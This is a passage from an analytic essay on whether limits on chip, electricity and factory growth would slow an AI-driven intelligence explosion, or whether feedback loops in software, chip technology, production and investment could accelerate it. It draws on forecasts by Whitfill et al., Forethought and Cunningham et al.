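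Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish more useful figures: how fast their internal algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and inference, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The spending figures would replace the assumed weights in the table on experiment compute, where raising the weight from zero to one half is enough to reverse the conclusion.

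## Where compute growth comes from and whether AI can speed it up

In the equations so far, the modeller chooses how fast the stock of chips grows, whether it triples every year or stays fixed. In practice, growth depends on whether developers can find the money, electricity and factory capacity. It could slow just as AI systems take over research, or speed up if those systems help to design chips, make them, or earn the money to pay for them.

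### How long exponential chip growth can last

Computing capacity grows because companies spend more on chips and because each dollar buys more computation. Hardware gains of 1.3-fold a year, the figure Tadepalli uses, explain only a small part of recent growth. For capacity to keep growing 2.6-fold a year, spending would have to double every year, reaching 32 times its starting level after five years. For example, if spending on AI chips started at a hypothetical 0.5% of the world's economic output, it would reach 16% by then.

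No industry can keep that up for long. Cunningham and colleagues list capital and the growth of the wider economy among the possible constraints on compute. If spending on chips eventually grew only as fast as the world economy, at about 3% a year, capacity would grow about 34% a year. That is 0.3 log points, less than a third of the recent rate.

Electricity is another possible constraint. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, to between 10% and 30%. Chips of the current kind could also become about 200 times more energy-efficient. Together these would allow 20,000-fold growth in compute, which is about ten years of growth at 2.6-fold a year. Without the efficiency gains, growth at that rate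 could last just under five years. Both periods are upper limits, because someone would still have to build the power stations and outbid other buyers of electricity.

The physical limits are much further away. Today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. If an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, a perfect conventional chip could perform 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, more than a million times as many as now. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy captures today. These limits leave room for much more compute, but they don't determine how quickly it could grow.

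Chip factories are a nearer constraint. New ones take years to build, so output over the next few years depends mostly on factories that already exist or are under construction. Companies can divert capacity from phones and other products to AI chips, but they can divert it only once. If AI chips already took a fifth of the suitable capacity, diversion could raise output at most fivefold, which is less than two years of growth at the recent rate. Large models also need fast memory, which a count of operations leaves out, so a memory shortage could hold research back while H kept rising.

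### What a slowdown would delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what slower compute growth would do to AI capabilities. Their measure is METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate. They assume that the horizon depends on effective training compute, and that software improves through experiments:

growth of time horizon = k × (growth of training compute + growth of software efficiency)

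growth of software efficiency = r × growth of experiment compute

Here k is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective training compute rises by 1%. If training and experiment compute both grow at the rate gH, the two lines combine into one:

growth of time horizon = k × (1 + r) × gH

Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the time horizon. Software offers no escape, because it depends on the same chips.

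The formula holds only if k stays constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with compute in roughly a straight line over about a 10,000-fold range. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model used its training data. The line bent down slightly at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive.

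The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its computing costs, which The Information reported in September 2025. Based on these projections, OpenAI's compute would follow its historical trend until about 2028 and then grow more slowly. If the historical trend continued, AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate in 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach it in 2033. At an 80% success rate, the slowdown would delay the one-month horizon by seven years.

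Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If k shrinks as models grow, as the bend in the data weakly suggests, the delays are even longer, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's own researchers expected a milder effect. They wrote that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but that companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. The disagreement is about whether people can substitute for compute in research. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to their model, halving compute growth still lowers horizon growth by about 45%, provided staff numbers keep growing at their usual pace. Offsetting much more of the slowdown would require a much larger workforce, and AI is the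 obvious source of one.

Small errors in the growth rate change the forecast a lot. The METR paper calculates that if the horizon starts at 39 minutes and doubles every 218 days, it will reach one month in about 4.8 years. Starting with half the horizon would add 218 days, while doubling half as fast would add 4.8 years.

The projected delays may be too long. One reason is that Whitfill and colleagues assume software growth drops to its new rate at once. They say the adjustment takes only months while compute is growing quickly, and slightly longer after a slowdown. But in the basic research equation, the adjustment gets slower as compute growth falls. If r is 1, λ and β are both 0.5, and compute growth falls from 1.1 to 0.3 log points a year, software growth would also fall toward 0.3, but it would still be 0.8 after one year, 0.65 after two and 0.46 after five. Much of the expected loss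 would therefore arrive years later than they assume.

The trend has also sped up. The study starts from horizons doubling every seven months, the rate for 2019 to 2025, but since 2023 they have doubled every 131 days. At the faster pace, the doublings that the study expected to take until 2029 would be complete around the end of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. World compute growth did not speed up over the same period, which counts somewhat against a model in which horizons follow compute. Perhaps the leading companies' own compute grew faster. Recent models also use more compute while they answer, which the study leaves out because it measures only training and experiment compute.

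The larger limitation, which they acknowledge, is that they treat experiments as the only input to software research. This assumption rules out an SIE from the start, so their forecast applies only until one begins.

### Automation before or after the slowdown

Whether AI systems take over research before or after compute growth slows could therefore make a difference of years. METR's researchers expected substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours. That is around two doublings short of a one-month horizon, so even on the older trend it could happen at about the time OpenAI's compute growth begins to slow. But substantial automation falls short of full automation, and if the remaining tasks require time horizons of a month or more at high reliability, AI systems might not automate them until after the slowdown.

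The table uses the earlier example, in which software grows at 2.8 log points a year just after full automation and research needs only labour. It shows software growth three years later under three rates of chip growth. The rate in the middle column is roughly what chip growth would be if spending on chips grew no faster than the world economy.

| r | Chips tripling yearly | Chips growing 1.35× a year | Fixed chips |
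|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 14.6 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 1.2 | infinite after 1.8 years | infinite after 2.8 years | infinite after 3.6 years |

At r = 0.8, software progress speeds up with rapid chip growth but slows down without it, because software growth rises only when r > gA/(gA + gH). The initial threshold is 0.72 if chips triple every year and 0.90 if they grow at 0.3 log points a year. On the rough distribution used earlier, the slower chip growth lowers the chance of an initial acceleration from 73% to 63%.

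That comparison assumes automation arrives shortly after the slowdown, while software is still improving at its old pace. If it arrives many years later, software growth will have slowed as well. If both rates have fallen to 27% of their former values, the ratio gA/(gA + gH) returns to its original value, as does the 73%. The chance of acceleration would then be about the same, but software would double about every eleven months after automation instead of every three.

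If r is above 1, the order mainly affects when the explosion happens. A developer that automates research before compute growth slows could go through the explosion on chips it already owns, and the later shortage would hardly matter. One that doesn't might wait years longer for automation. Its stock of chips would grow in the meantime, but at 1.35-fold a year, three years would add only about 150%, compared with 2,600% at the old rate.

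### Three loops and their delays

Compute growth could also speed up. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates how likely each feedback loop is to sustain an acceleration by itself. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of chip designers such as Nvidia, manufacturers such as TSMC, and equipment makers such as ASML. The chips get better, but the number of factories stays the same. In the chip production loop, AI and robots handle the whole production process, from mining raw materials to building and running factories.

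| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Chance together with the loops above it | Room to grow, in factors of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | training a new model (about three months) | 50% | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology | adapting factories and printing new chips (many months) | 65% | 75% | 6 |
| Chip production | building new factories (years) | 80% | 90% | 5 on Earth, 14 using all the sun's energy |

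Forethought calls these numbers very rough. They also leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, and Forethought assumes that AI has already taken over the work in question.

The feedback loops with the longest delays, chip technology and chip production, are the most likely to accelerate. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so doubling the inputs at least doubles output unless raw materials run short, and any improvement in the robots favours acceleration. The evidence for chip technology is that each doubling of research inputs has historically led to roughly five doublings in the computation a dollar buys.

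That figure can be consistent with the well-known finding, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that semiconductors, like agriculture, need ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. If an industry doubles its research effort while its product improves 32-fold (five doublings), r is 5 even though ideas have become harder to find. Forethought expects r to fall once AI labour grows without matching growth in laboratories and equipment, and as chips approach their physical limits, so it gives this loop only a 65% chance.

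If success in software and in chip technology were independent, the chance that at least one loop could accelerate alone would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.35, or about 83%. Forethought's combined estimate is lower, at 75%, even though it also includes the case where neither loop could accelerate alone but the two could together. These estimates are consistent only if the loops tend to succeed or fail for the same reasons, as they would if AI systems turned out to be poor researchers in general.

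AI should automate software research before hardware research. AI developers have direct access to their own software work and can test their ideas on a computer. Hardware research is more varied, depends on skills that experts at other companies pass on in person, and requires physical experiments. Among hardware improvements, new chip designs take effect soonest, since a factory can often print them straight away. An improvement to one of ASML's machines takes effect only after somebody has built and installed the new machine.

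A better chip design also doesn't improve the chips already in data centres, but it spreads through the stock faster when capacity is growing quickly. If capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and nobody retires old chips, those made in the past year supply 62% of it. If the stock had stopped growing and chips lasted five years, the share would be only about a fifth. A spending slowdown would therefore also delay the benefits of AI-designed chips.

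### When two weak loops are enough

Neither loop has to be strong enough by itself. Let automated labour, A × H, work on both software and hardware. Write rA for the number of times software efficiency doubles when research labour doubles, and rH for the same number in hardware. Under steady growth, each technology improves at its own return multiplied by the growth of labour:

gA = rA × (gA + gH)

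gH = rH × (gA + gH)

Adding the two lines gives:

gA + gH = (rA + rH) × (gA + gH)

If rA + rH is exactly 1, this holds at any growth rate, and progress is exponential. If the sum is below 1, the only solution is zero growth, and progress fades unless something outside the loops keeps pushing. If the sum is above 1, growth cannot be steady and accelerates:

rA + rH > 1

If returns are 0.8 in software and 0.3 in hardware, one doubling of research labour yields 0.8 doublings of software and 0.3 of hardware, which together make 1.1 new doublings of labour. Those yield 1.21 more, which yield 1.33, and so on. With software alone, each round would be smaller than the last. Dividing the workforce between software and hardware research in fixed proportions slows progress in both, but the rounds still grow as long as the two returns sum to more than 1.

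The required hardware return of 0.3 is far below the historical 5. AI labour would contribute 0.3 even if it deserved only 6% of the weight in hardware research, with laboratories and machinery taking the rest. The joint condition is weaker than the condition for an SIE on the returns to research, but it also requires AI to take over the research of a second industry. The critics hold instead that an explosion involving super-exponential growth in chips needs a much stronger condition than an SIE does.

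The acceleration may be very slow to appear, though. The next table starts when AI has automated both kinds of research. Spending on chips stays constant, and hardware at first improves 1.3-fold a year. Software has λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, as before, and hardware has λ = 0.3 and β = 1. The last column shows what would happen if hardware kept improving 1.3-fold a year without help from AI.

| Years after automation | gA, both loops | Yearly hardware gain, both loops | gA, software loop only |
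|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 1.3× | 2.8 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.6× | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.9× | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.2× | 1.9 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 3.0× | 1.7 |

Software progress slows in both cases for almost two years, and an observer would have trouble telling them apart during that time. Progress takes about four years to regain its original pace, and the model reaches infinity after about twelve. This version is optimistic because it assumes that every hardware discovery immediately improves all existing chips.

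Feedback loops below the threshold still amplify ordinary growth. Let h be the growth rate of chips from causes outside the loops, such as investors' willingness to spend more. In the long run, effective compute grows at h/(1 − rA − rH). If the software return rA is 0.8 and AI doesn't help with hardware (rH = 0), effective compute grows at 5h. If rH is just 0.1, it grows at 10h.

### Paying for the chips

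AI can increase the supply of chips without any contribution to hardware research, by earning money. In their fuller model, Cunningham and colleagues let AI capabilities raise economic output, and the output then finances more compute and data collection. Each time effective compute doubles, let spending on chips double m times. The same algebra as before adds this investment loop to the others:

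rA + rH + m > 1

With returns of 0.6 in software and 0.1 in hardware, spending would have to grow by a little more than 0.3 doublings for each doubling of effective compute. This loop has its own delay because customers have to adopt AI before it earns revenue, though investors can shorten the delay by paying in advance.

The investment loop also relies on different abilities from the software loop. A system that improved only at the narrow tasks of AI research might speed up its own development considerably but bring in little extra revenue to invest.

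The investment loop also amplifies slowdowns. Suppose software has a return of 0.6 and m is 0.2, while hardware improves at 0.26 log points a year through human research. Effective compute then grows at 0.26/0.2, or 1.3 log points a year. If hardware progress slowed by 0.1 log points a year, effective compute growth would fall by 0.5, because slower AI progress would reduce revenue and therefore the next round of purchases. Whitfill and colleagues leave this effect out because they take OpenAI's spending plans as fixed.

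### The general condition and a six-year simulation

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model the whole economy this way, as an innovation network in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. For instance, better software might improve chip design, and better chips then support more software research. Higher output also funds more research. Growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The inequality with rA, rH and m is a simple case of the same idea.

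They then simulate an economy calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years.

The 5% can be enough because the returns from the loops add together, and near the threshold a small addition can decide the outcome. If software had a return of 0.97, another 0.05 from everything else would bring the total above 1 and turn a slowdown into an acceleration. Further from the threshold, the same 0.05 would not change the outcome, so the result depends on the simulated economy already being close to explosive growth once AI has automated software research. Bottlenecks don't overturn the result in the model if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, but that is a demanding condition when the remaining tasks include running a chip factory.

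The six years shouldn't be read as a predicted date either. If a new factory takes about three years to build, only two generations of factories fit into that period. A theorem about generation times in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* implies that a feedback loop can produce a singularity only if the time each cycle takes shrinks towards zero. That time might get much closer to zero in a software loop than in a loop that depends on building factories. The simulation is therefore better evidence that growth could become very fast within several years than that it would become infinite.

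Cunningham and colleagues, in a paper Halperin also worked on, build on this network model, but their calibration finds that the feedback is not currently strong enough. This is compatible with the earlier result because the calibration describes AI research today, when people still do much of the work, while the earlier result describes what might follow once AI has taken over software research completely.

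### Whether this answers the critics

Critics reply that a feedback loop in which AI speeds up chip production, and the added chips improve AI, would be a different and slower kind of explosion than a software-driven one. They add that AI has not visibly sped up chip production.

They are right on the definition, because an SIE holds the chip stock fixed. But the older term, "intelligence explosion", fits the slower kind at least as well. Solomonoff's early example and the roboticist Hans Moravec's later equations both described AI labour speeding up progress in chips. Someone who says that compute growth makes an "intelligence explosion" more likely may mean this broader event. In that case Forethought's estimates support the claim, since the odds rise with each hardware loop. However, those increases come from AI accelerating the growth of compute, not from compute continuing to grow at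 its present rate.

The evidence on chip production also favours the critics so far. Sales of AI computing power have grown more slowly since 2024 than they did in 2023. If AI were already accelerating the industry, growth should have sped up. Companies buy these chips because AI has become valuable, so the investment loop has probably been operating, but it hasn't been strong enough to raise the growth rate.

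As Chan and colleagues point out, better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. The industry has had this feedback loop for decades without runaway growth, so we learn little from the use of AI in chip design unless it also makes the next generation of chips arrive sooner or improve more.

Current sales figures can't show whether the hardware loops are about to become strong, because sales lag far behind any help AI gives with design or manufacturing. A design that AI improved this year may not reach data centres in quantity until next year or later, and a factory that AI helped to plan would take even longer. Shorter design cycles, or hardware gains well above 1.3-fold a year, would be earlier signs that the loops were strengthening.

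The critics' word "slower" fits the early stages of this growth better than the later ones. Forethought thinks the delays would shrink as AI improved factory-building technology, and it cites fruit flies, whose population can double in days, as proof that complicated computing machinery can reproduce quickly. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and robots may never copy chip factories at anything like that pace, so the example shows only that such fast reproduction is physically possible.

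The loops could also run one after another. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves a thousandfold and then stalls, so further progress depends on a slow industrial expansion. In another, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI then shortens the delays in chip technology and production so much that these loops also start quickly, leading to a fast hardware explosion.

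The kind of explosion would also affect who controls it. An explosion in software alone would favour whoever already owns the most chips and the best algorithms, probably a company in the United States. One that needed better chips would give Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands influence through their chip industries. If it needed new factories, mines and power stations on a vast scale, Forethought expects China and the Gulf states to play a larger part, because they can build quickly and face fewer regulatory obstacles.
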